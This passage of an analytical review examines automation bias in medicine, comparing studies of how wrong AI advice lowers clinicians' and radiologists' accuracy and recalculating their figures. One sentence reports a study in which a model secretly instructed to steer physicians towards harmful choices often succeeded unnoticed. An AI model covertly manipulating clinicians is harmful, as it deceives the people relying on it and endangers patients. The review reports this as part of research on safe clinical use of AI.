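The editorial on the 2023 Michigan trial predicted that time pressure would worsen automation bias. The trauma experiment can't test this because all participants worked under time pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues review two studies, neither of which used experts, that suggest the effect depends on when the advice arrives. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and people moved away from wrong predictions more when they had more time. Cao and colleagues asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time accepted it more often.

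In both cases, time pressure seems to have made people stick with whatever came first. If so, wrong advice would be most likely to mislead rushed physicians when they see it before forming their own view, as physicians did in the 2021 radiograph experiment.

Holding back advice in an emergency could lead a team to prepare blood for a child who doesn't need it. An earlier recommendation could prevent this, but it would be based on less information and so be wrong more often.

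### What clinicians said about the recommendations

Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 19 physicians and interviewed nine emergency physicians about what the display should show. In the survey, 17 wanted recommended treatments, and only three wanted information on how well the model performed. A comment from one interviewed physician suggested why recommendations appealed to them: a label of "medium risk" would leave the physician asking "is it recommended, or is it not?" But interviewees also wanted to be free to overrule the AI, and worried about the legal consequences if the patient's record showed they had.

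In written answers after the experiment, eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, often as a check on a decision they had already made, and twelve said they had ignored them. An emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A senior surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting" and distrusted the AI because nobody had explained how it was trained. Few physicians in the survey had asked for similar information, which the FDA recommends that developers provide.

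One surgical resident described "learning from the AI" and expected to find it harder to contradict in a real emergency. Junior staff may therefore follow wrong advice more in real emergencies than in the experiment, where participants answered alone with no team watching them.

Participants worried less about the summaries, which one called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that clinicians may therefore check a summary less carefully than a recommendation. They suggest that the display also list what the team has not yet measured, so that a short list of abnormalities doesn't look like a complete examination.

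### Correct AI markings for pneumothorax

A much larger survey of emergency clinicians included no wrong AI output. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments to read 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. About half of the doctors were general practitioners, and the others were emergency medicine residents or specialists. The doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax. They then saw the same X-ray with the output of hChestXR, a commercial program that draws a box around a suspected pneumothorax, and said whether they would order a CT scan.

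The researchers used only X-rays on which the program's output matched an earlier CT scan. The survey therefore shows how correct output changes a decision to order a scan, but it can't measure automation bias.

The researchers had expected the AI to reduce CT use, but the share of answers in favour of a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Much of that rise comes from how they coded the answers. Before doctors saw the AI's output, only "I am not sure, I would order further imaging" counted as wanting a scan. A doctor who saw a pneumothorax and would have ordered a scan to confirm it couldn't say so until the second question. Answers to the two questions also contradicted each other in 30% of cases, and the rise is considerably smaller without them.

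| X-rays | Change in answers favouring CT, all answers | Contradictory answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | +18.6 points | +5.1 points |
| Subtle pneumothorax | +35.2 points | +18.6 points |
| No pneumothorax | +5.7 points | +0.3 points |

In the five subtle cases, doctors answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and for 211 of those answers (62%) they chose a CT scan after seeing the AI's box. Some of the 211 answers may be unreliable, because doctors had no option to report that the AI had made them want a scan.

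Cırıl and colleagues report that the AI raised the share of subtle cases "captured" from 54.8% to 85.0%, but this overstates the AI's contribution. They counted a case as captured if the doctor either saw the pneumothorax at first or wanted a scan at the end, so the share could not fall. The increase also includes 138 cases in which the doctor was unsure and already wanted a scan before seeing the AI's box. Without these, the AI added 211 of 1,155 cases, or 18 percentage points instead of 30.

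Doctors might also send many patients for a scan because of a false box, although they could be better at dismissing one than the 62% suggests. The scan would usually correct the mistake, but it would add radiation and delay. A pneumothorax that the program failed to mark could be more dangerous, because a doctor reassured by the unmarked image would not order a scan.

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared hChestXR with one emergency physician and found that the program contributed most to detecting pneumothorax, nodules or masses, and rib fractures. The physician more often caught collapsed areas of lung, fluid in the lungs and hazy patches that the program had missed. Fluid and hazy patches are common signs of heart failure and pneumonia, so the survey's results may not carry over to acute respiratory failure.

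### How few emergency physicians have faced wrong advice

The 2021 radiograph experiment by Gaube and colleagues included 47 emergency physicians, and the trauma experiment included 10. Neither study reported separately how emergency physicians responded to wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues combined them with internists, and the trauma researchers compared specialties only on overall accuracy.

A larger study in Sydney has the right design to fill this gap. *The Sydney Hospital Using AI to Improve Diagnoses Under Pressure* (Thomson, 2025) reports that 200 emergency department doctors each diagnosed 18 cases with chest X-rays, with help from a commercial AI on a random half. The AI was known to miss something or raise a false alarm on four of the X-rays. If every doctor saw all four, the study has about 400 answers given with wrong AI output and 400 given without AI, enough to estimate fairly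 precisely how much a real product's errors reduce doctors' accuracy on the same cases.

The news reports give only the average effect. The AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 5.9% and improved decisions about patient management by 3.2%, according to The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays*. The first figure is probably in percentage points, because Thomson reports one misdiagnosis prevented for every 17 patients, and 1 in 17 is 5.9%. Doctors could have improved that much on average and still done much worse on the four X-rays the AI got wrong. For example, a gain of 10 points on the other 14 X-rays and a loss of about 8 points on those four would average out to a gain of 5.9 points.

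## Chatbot recommendations with planted errors (Lahore, 2025 and 2026)

Chatbots explain their advice in fluent prose, and physicians can often choose whether to read it. Between June and August 2025, a team led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) offered 44 physicians in Pakistan written recommendations from ChatGPT-4o on six cases. Half of the physicians got the unaltered recommendations. The other half got versions with errors planted in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

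The 14 points are hard to compare with the Michigan losses because the trial's comparison group had good AI advice instead of no AI, and because the score averages across cases with and without flawed advice.

### Six cases and three planted errors

Every participant had a medical degree and had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to each group. Both groups had 75 minutes for the same six cases and could use conventional reference sources as well as the chatbot's recommendations. They had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, compared with two minutes in the Dokkyo trial, so lack of time is unlikely to explain any planted errors that physicians missed.

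LUMS's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registration of the trial, describes the planted errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. The trial therefore tests whether physicians catch mistakes they have the training to recognize. By contrast, many of the AI's own mistakes in the Dokkyo and 2025 Michigan experiments came in cases that physicians found hard anyway.

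Participants did not have to read the recommendations. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, and the six patients were fictitious. The registrations don't name the diseases or limit them to emergencies, so the trial is evidence about diagnosis in general more than about acute care.

### What the scores count

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Difference, in points | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
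|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Adjustment made both differences larger. This can happen in a small trial if the group given flawed advice happens to have the stronger physicians. Readers who distrust adjustments can use the unadjusted figures, which are smaller but still substantial.

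The reasoning score covers much more than the diagnosis. LUMS's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), a second registration, sets out the marking scheme. Physicians named three possible diagnoses and earned a point for each plausible one, up to two points for findings that supported a diagnosis, and up to two for findings that opposed it. The leading diagnosis was worth two points, and the next steps in investigating the patient also earned points. If the graders marked the findings separately for each of the three diagnoses, the leading diagnosis contributed about a tenth of the total. Physicians could therefore score well with the wrong diagnosis, and could lose points for weak reasons even when their diagnosis was right.

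The leading diagnosis is closer to what the other experiments call accuracy. Physicians with flawed advice got it wrong in about 24% of cases, compared with about 9.5% in the other group. These rates are inferred from average scores of 76.1% and 90.5%, because a physician could earn half marks. The published standard deviations suggest that this hardly ever happened. If every score had been 0% or 100%, the standard deviations would have been 42.6 and 29.3 points, and the trial reported 42.5 and 28.9.

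Sources use "accuracy" for both pairs of figures from the trial. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article, gives 76% and 90%, the figures for the leading diagnosis.

### The loss on the flawed cases alone

The group with planted errors still had sound advice on three of its six cases. The overall difference is therefore an average of two effects:

overall loss = (loss on the flawed cases + loss on the unaltered cases) / 2

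If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was twice the overall loss, or 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 on the leading diagnosis. Without adjustment, the losses are 23 and 29 points.

But the errors may also have affected scores on the unaltered cases. A physician who caught a mistake in the second case might have doubted good advice in the third. If that doubt lowered scores on the unaltered cases by 4 points, the loss on the flawed ones was 24 points instead of 28. If wariness instead made physicians work harder and raised their scores on the unaltered cases, the loss on the flawed ones was more than 28 points.

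The flawed advice probably hurt some answers badly and had no effect on others. Scores varied more in the group with planted errors, where the standard deviation was 30.5 points compared with 19.7. If every answer to a flawed case had dropped by 23 points, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 23. The rest of the increase suggests that physicians tended either to avoid the error or to base much of their answer on it.

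Some of the physicians who avoided the planted errors may never have seen them. If 30% of physicians ignored the recommendations throughout, only the other 70% could have been misled, and the average loss on flawed cases among those who read them was about 40 points (28 / 0.7). The 40 points estimate the effect of opening a flawed recommendation, whereas the 28 points describe the effect of a hospital making one available.

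All of these figures depend on a few planted errors. The confidence intervals reflect chance differences between physicians, but not how much the result would change with different errors. The effect of wrong advice varied widely between X-rays in the ChestAId experiment, and a different set of three errors in Lahore could have produced a much larger or smaller drop.

### How much of the loss was missing help

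A 28-point loss on the flawed cases could mean that wrong advice made physicians perform worse than they would have without AI, or only that it failed to help them. The trial had no group without AI to show which, but an earlier trial by the same team had one. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians worked through up to six cases. Those with a language model and conventional resources scored 71.4%, and those with conventional resources alone scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

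If ChatGPT's unaltered advice helped the later group by the same 27.5 points, these physicians would have scored about 57% without it (84.9 − 27.5). A loss of 23 to 28 points on the flawed cases would leave them at 57% to 62%, close to their estimated score with no AI. Under this assumption, the planted errors cancelled the chatbot's benefit and did little further damage.

This estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the chatbot could help physicians equally with the cases in both trials. Scores were higher in the later trial, which suggests that its cases were easier and physicians needed less help. If the chatbot's benefit in that trial was only 15 points, physicians would have scored 70% alone, and flawed advice would have lowered their scores by 8 to 13 points. The published results are compatible with both estimates.

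*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* provides firmer evidence that wrong advice reduces physicians' accuracy, as it recorded their answers before and after they saw the advice. Dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, and their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they read the advice. The published counts allow the results to be split by whether the advice was right or wrong.

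| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 644 | 92 |
| Correct before the advice | 473 | 48 |
| Correct after the advice | 577 | 31 |
| Change in accuracy | +16 points | −18 points |

The 18-point loss was measured on the same people answering the same questions twice, and it resulted from mistakes the model made by itself. Committing to an answer first did not prevent the loss, although it may have reduced it. However, the test was far from acute care and used multiple-choice questions, which may make it easier to switch to someone else's answer.

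In that study, wrong advice lowered accuracy slightly more than right advice raised it. If the Lahore losses split the same way, about half of the gap on the flawed cases came from the harm done by wrong advice and half from the lack of right advice. The true split could be quite different, but it would be a mistake to count all 28 points as harm.

### Wrong suggestions in simulated consultations

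Cusacovich and colleagues tested an AI assistant with Spanish family physicians in 260 simulated consultations. The assistant produced suggestions in all of them but displayed them in only 140. In the other 120, the researchers recorded the hidden suggestions and compared them with the physicians' diagnoses.

The virtual patient was a language model that answered the physician's spoken questions from a fixed case description and could report examination findings. The assistant had access only to this conversation, so its suggestions depended on what the physician had asked, as they would in a clinic. Poor questioning could therefore mislead both the physician and the assistant.

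| Physician's first diagnosis | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Matched a wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Matched a right suggestion | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions was probably coincidence, since agreement was already 40% when physicians could not see the suggestions. The adjusted difference in agreement when they could see them was 17 points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the result is compatible with either no influence or a very strong one.

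Showing physicians the chatbot's suggestions raised their agreement with wrong suggestions by about as many percentage points as their agreement with right ones. The physicians showed little sign of telling the two apart, although agreement with right suggestions had less room to rise because physicians already matched nearly two-thirds of them without seeing them.

The counts also give a rough estimate of physicians' accuracy when the assistant was wrong. Their first diagnosis was correct in 14 of 47 consultations (30%) with the suggestion hidden and 6 of 51 (12%) with it displayed. The 14 and 6 come from subtracting the matches with correct suggestions from all correct first diagnoses, which assumes that a correct physician always matched a correct suggestion. The 18-point drop is about the same as in the dermatology study, but the similarity may be chance, because a simple calculation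 gives a confidence interval of roughly 2 to 34 points and the two sets of consultations did not contain exactly the same cases.

On average, the assistant still helped. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations with at least one correct diagnosis rose from 62% to 75% after adjustment. The researchers chose 40 difficult cases and barred other reference sources, which favoured the AI. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' listed affiliations.

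The gain came from the harder cases. On the easiest quarter, accuracy fell by 7.7 points when physicians could see the suggestions. The method exaggerates this drop, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that AI advice distracts physicians when they don't need it. Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well physicians had done on them without AI. A case could rank as easy partly because a few unaided physicians had been lucky, and accuracy on such a case would tend to fall in any second group of consultations.

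### Whether the effect is peculiar to machines

The Lahore result could be an effect of wrong information from any source. If so, a specialist's mistaken note would have misled the physicians just as much, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for the effect.

The trial can't test the objection because all the advice was attributed to ChatGPT. That would have required a third group that received the same flawed text attributed to a consultant. Experiments that varied the stated source mostly support the objection. In the 2021 radiograph experiment, the AI label made no detectable difference to accuracy. The news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted consultation advice at nearly identical rates whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist.

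The objection is a good one against the trial's title, but a missed diagnosis is just as bad for the patient even if a colleague's error would have had the same effect. Hospitals also need to know how often each source is wrong and how many patients one mistake affects, and an experiment that varies the label on the advice measures neither.

The objection matters most for the choice of remedy. Warnings about AI would make sense if physicians trusted machines in particular too much. But if they have trouble recognising any plausible mistake, warnings would make them reject good advice as well as bad, and help in telling the two apart would be more useful.

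The Lahore team's own results point to the second problem. In the earlier trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so the physicians must not have used much of its good advice. In the later trial, physicians with the same kind of training accepted bad advice. Excessive trust can't explain both results. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* makes a similar argument about its participants. Physicians who deferred to the AI indiscriminately would adopt nearly all of its correct advice and resist almost none of its wrong advice, but when the dermatology physicians disagreed with the model, they adopted correct advice 64% of the time and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 65% of the time.

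Unlike a written note, a chatbot can reply, but the Lahore design left this out. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, found that a model secretly instructed to steer physicians towards harmful choices succeeded at least once with most of them, and few suspected it.

### What the 20 hours of training did

Physicians in the Lahore trial were still vulnerable to AI errors that the researchers had designed to be catchable, even after 20 hours of instruction that included practice in evaluating AI output. The trial can't show whether the training affected automation bias, because everyone had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points, or 25. The trial therefore doesn't support Ashoo's claim that AI training made no difference to automation bias.

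The course may have been too general. In the earlier trial, physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led that trial, told LUMS that the AI seemed to have missed warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances in these cases. A physician can notice these omissions by comparing the recommendation with the patient's history. Training in that comparison, with feedback on missed errors, would be worth testing against a general course. The test would also need an untrained group.

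Spotting a false statement is also a different skill from making the right diagnosis. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. The Lahore physicians seem to have done much better on the flawed cases, still naming the right disease in 54% to 62% of them if the planted errors affected only those cases. Some had not read the advice, and others may have missed a false detail that did not change their diagnosis.

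### Colour-coded confidence signals

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the LUMS researchers registered a 2026 trial of two cues meant to reduce automation bias as physicians read chatbot recommendations. As in the first trial, AI-trained physicians work through six cases in about 75 minutes, and three of the recommendations contain planted errors. This time the recommendations come from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups have access to the same recommendations, but only one group sees the cues. The registration planned for 50 physicians.

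The first cue, shown at the top of the panel when a physician opens a recommendation, is ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets. The second is a colour for the individual recommendation, based on the average confidence that three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) reported in it.

| Colour | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard datasets |
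| Orange | Above that accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

A recommendation gets a green signal only if all three models are completely confident, so most would presumably be red or orange. A physician used to hospital alarms may also take red to mean "wrong", when in this scheme it means "less certain than usual". For example, if ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets were 90%, a recommendation with an average confidence of 88% would be red, even though it would usually be right if the confidence ratings were accurate.

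A hospital could produce the Lahore colour signals in practice, because they require only the case, the recommendation and three models to rate it. The 2025 Michigan experiment decided which predictions to withhold by using the correct diagnoses, which a system in clinical use would not have. The hospital would have to pay for the extra ratings and arrange to share patient data with several companies, but neither is an obstacle in principle.

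It is much less certain how well the colours would work on errors a model makes on its own, because planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect. Inserting a flaw into a sound recommendation makes it conflict with the case, and a capable model may notice the conflict. When a model makes its own mistake, the case is often misleading, and other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and rate it with high confidence. The colour would then reassure the physician about a wrong recommendation. GPT-5.1 would also be rating its own recommendations. A fair test would use recommendations that the AI got wrong unprompted, as the Dokkyo trial did.

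The accuracy figure at the top of the panel has a similar weakness. It comes from standard datasets and may be well above ChatGPT's accuracy on a hospital's own patients. In the trial it is bound to be misleading, since half of the recommendations contain errors. A physician who reads that ChatGPT is usually right could reasonably trust it more. Because the same group sees both cues, the trial can't show whether the colours helped despite the accuracy figure or together with it.

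The effect on unaltered recommendations matters as much as the effect on flawed ones. Suppose the signals raised scores by 10 points on the flawed cases, because physicians became more suspicious, and lowered them by 5 points on the others. With three flawed cases out of six, the average score would rise:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = +2.5 points

If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, as might happen with a good chatbot in a clinic, the same two effects would lower it:

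0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 points

The registered primary outcome is a single reasoning score, so a higher average in the group with signals would not be enough to recommend the signals. A hospital would need separate results for flawed and unaltered advice, and would have to weight them by how often its own chatbot is wrong.

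## How these losses compare with those of imaging readers

Much of the apparent difference between radiologists' losses and those in the Michigan study comes from the choice of measure. In some published results, wrong advice seems to lower radiologists' accuracy by 40 or even 60 percentage points, compared with 10 or 11 for the hospital clinicians in the Michigan study. The difference is smaller and much less certain when both groups are measured the same way.

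### One trial stated three ways

The diagnostic results of the 2025 Michigan experiment are complete enough to give all three measures. On the 28 wrong predictions, clinicians scored 63% unaided and 53% with AI, a same-case loss of 10 points. Jabbour and colleagues do not print unaided accuracy over all 135 predictions, but it follows from their figures for the two groups of predictions:

(28 × 63 + 107 × 80) / 135 = 76.5%

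Measured from the average baseline, the fall to 53% is a loss of about 23 points. Clinicians who saw the good predictions scored 86% on them, so the gap between correct and wrong predictions is 33 points. This gap and the 10-point loss (63 − 53) reflect the same clinician behavior. The gap is 23 points larger because good predictions raised accuracy by 6 points (86 − 80) and because baseline accuracy was 17 points higher on the other diagnoses (80 − 63).

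A study of hoarseness found a similar spread. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians in China to judge the likely cause of patients' hoarseness before anyone had looked at the larynx. The clinicians listened to voice recordings, read each patient's details and chose one of seven categories. One to two weeks later, they reviewed the same cases with their first answers and an AI's suggested category and reasoning.

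Accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points, from 38.6% to 29.9%, when it was wrong. The overall rise was 7.0 points, which implies that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time (0.67 × 14.7 − 0.33 × 8.7 = 7.0). That share and the overall unaided accuracy of 49.8% are enough to work out the other two measures. The Dokkyo list trial and the experiment with example X-rays also reported enough to calculate all three measures.

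| Study | Same-case loss | Average-baseline loss | Correct-versus-wrong gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Dokkyo list trial | 8 | 26 | 53 |
| Hou and colleagues | 9 | 20 | 40 |
| *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* | −3 | 11 | 37 |

So a gap of about 40 points can occur alongside a loss of 9 points on the same cases, or no loss at all. In the last row, the physicians did no better on the same difficult X-rays without AI.

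### Five radiologists looking for lung cancer

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful imaging study for this comparison, though also one of the smallest. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, each image carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud.

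Atalay, a thoracic radiologist, chose these results without using an AI and made 12 of the 90 wrong, labelling four cancers normal and eight cancer-free X-rays abnormal. The readers, who all co-wrote the paper, believed they were evaluating several new products. The team excluded one reader who suspected that the study was about the radiologists' behaviour.

The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file in two of the AI sessions and would be deleted in another. In the last session, the result would again be kept, and a box marked the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal.

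| What the radiologists saw | Cancers missed (4 X-rays) | Unneeded CT recommended (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Wrong result, kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Wrong result, deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Wrong result, kept on file, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

On the same cases, accuracy was 18 to 30 percentage points lower with AI than without it for the missed cancers, and 29 to 35 points lower for the false alarms. Weighted by the number of X-rays with each kind of error, accuracy was about 65% without AI and 32% to 39% with it, a loss of 25 to 33 points.

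The boxes seem to have reduced misses (P = 0.04), which is surprising because X-rays that the AI had labelled normal had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on the other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, so they could give more attention to the unmarked ones. However, the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity may explain the improvement just as well.

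The radiologists lost a larger share of their correct answers to the AI's false alarms than to its misses. False alarms removed 60% to 71% of the correct answers on X-rays without cancer, while misses removed 18% to 31% of those on X-rays with cancer. In the 2025 Michigan experiment, the losses were 22% for false alarms and 8% for misses.

The loss is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. Each session produced 20 readings of the mislabelled cancers and 40 of the mislabelled cancer-free images. The confidence interval for unneeded CT recommendations without AI runs from 19% to 82%. Atalay also chose which 12 images would carry the errors, and another radiologist might have picked images where the errors were easier or harder to spot.

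An older mammography study, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, found a loss of similar size. Alberdi and colleagues compared two groups of readers on cancers that a computer-aided detection program had failed to mark. Readers without the program identified 46% of these cancers and readers with it identified 21%, a loss of 25 percentage points on the same cases.

### Why the largest radiologist experiment gives no comparable loss

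Five radiologists are too few to support firm conclusions, but Agarwal and colleagues ran a far larger experiment with 227 professional radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read X-rays remotely for hospitals. The radiologists gave probabilities for a range of findings on chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's probabilities. The AI agreed with the reference, set by five experienced chest radiologists, better than 78% of the participants did. On average, seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly change how close participants came to the reference.

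The average combines effects in opposite directions. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. A prediction can do harm even when it is on the correct side of the threshold. For example, an AI score of 45% can make a radiologist who is rightly sure that a lung is clear less confident.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 of the radiologists and grouped the results by the size of the AI's error. They measured error as a probability's distance from the experts' average, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the table, a positive number means the AI brought radiologists closer to the experts.

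| Size of the AI's error | All errors | AI's probability too low | AI's probability too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 | +2.7 | −2.9 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 | no cases | −16.8 |

The larger the error in the AI's prediction, the more it reduced the radiologists' accuracy, and most of the loss came from predictions that were too high. Some predictions that were much too low even improved accuracy. This could happen if the radiologists' own estimates were lower still and they raised them after seeing the AI's, but Yu and colleagues warn against using these figures to infer how the radiologists were thinking.

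The 16.8 points should not be compared directly with the 10 points from Michigan, because a shift in a radiologist's probability estimate does not always change the diagnosis. When a finding is absent, a radiologist who moves 17 points towards the wrong answer, from 10% to 27%, still makes the right diagnosis, while one who moves from 45% to 62% now makes the wrong one. The largest errors were also very rare, with 371 judgements in the bottom row and 176,130 in the top one.

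Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, converted the probabilities from all 227 radiologists into yes-or-no answers. Accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it, averaged over 15 findings and over both right and wrong AI predictions. Martin does not report accuracy separately for the cases the AI got wrong. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate the loss on those same cases, but none of the three papers reports it.

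### Pathologists, sonographers and other readers

Some recent studies report how often readers agreed with a wrong AI, which can overstate the AI's effect because readers might have made some of the same mistakes alone. For example, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. The results reported for these cases do not include how often the same readers would have been wrong without the AI.

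In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 (77.5%). But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The other 12 changed from right to wrong.

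The pathologists in that trial followed wrong advice in 77.5% of readings, but their same-case loss was at most about 11 points. They were right in 26 of the 120 readings with AI and could have been right in no more than 39 without it. That maximum includes the 12 readings they first got right and later got wrong. It also assumes that they were right from the start in all 26, and in the one reading where the final diagnosis was neither correct nor the AI's. The ultrasound figures might also be larger than the same-case loss.

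Two studies of other types of images compare readers by experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in a vessel wall that can burst) on MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms on harmless variants that resemble an aneurysm. For these false alarms, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 62% to 44% across all readers, with inexperienced readers accounting for most of the drop.

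*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's interpretations of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's decision and heat map. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among students. Readers had already chosen an answer before they saw the feedback, which may have made them less willing to change it.

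The most striking imaging figures come from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. According to Sánchez, when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category, inexperienced readers were correct 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46%. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* explains that accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were correct. The drops of 37 to 60 points are therefore differences between accuracy with correct suggestions and accuracy with wrong ones.

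### Clinical and imaging results together

The table groups the results by measure. Accuracy is in percent and losses are in percentage points.

| Study | Readers and material | Accuracy compared | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same-case loss** | | | |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | 63 → 53 | 10 |
| Dokkyo list trial | Physicians, written histories | 39 → 31 | 8 |
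| Spanish simulated consultations | Family physicians, spoken interviews | 30 → 12 | 18 |
| Dermatology multiple-choice test | Dermatology physicians, written questions | 52 → 34 | 18 |
| ChatGPT-5 dermatology study | Junior residents, published cases | 15 → 8 (medians) | 8 |
| Hou and colleagues | Ear, nose and throat clinicians, voices | 39 → 30 | 9 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Radiologists, chest X-rays | 65 → 32 to 39 | 25 to 33 |
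| Alberdi and colleagues | Mammogram readers, unmarked cancers | 46 → 21 | 25 |
| *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* | Mixed physicians, chest X-rays | 24 → 27 | −3 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists, lung tissue | at most 33 → 22 | at most 11 |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Readers of brain scans, false alarms only | 62 → 44 (rated unremarkable) | 18 |
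| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | X-ray readers, including students | change only | 5 |
| **Average-baseline loss** | | | |
| Michigan trial of biased models, 2023 | Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | 73 → 62 | 11 |
| **Correct-versus-wrong gap** | | | |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists, chest X-rays | 90 → 50 | 40 |
| Gaube and colleagues | Internists and emergency physicians, same X-rays | 75 → 38 | 38 |
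| ChestAId experiment | Mixed physicians, same X-rays | 85 to 93 → 24 to 26 | 59 to 69 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists, mammograms | 80 to 82 → 20 to 46 | 37 to 60 |
| Trauma experiment | Emergency and surgical clinicians, treatment decisions | 65 → 51 | 14 |
| Lahore chatbot trial | Physicians, leading diagnosis | 90 → 76 | 14 (18 adjusted) |
| **No comparable figure** | | | |
| Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, Martin | Radiologists, chest X-rays | probability error, or all cases together | none |
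| *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* | Ultrasound readers | agreement with wrong AI | none |

Same-case losses for clinical and imaging readers overlap. Clinical readers lost between 8 and 18 points, while results for imaging readers ranged from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 33. Most imaging results fall within or below the clinical range, and only two are clearly above it.

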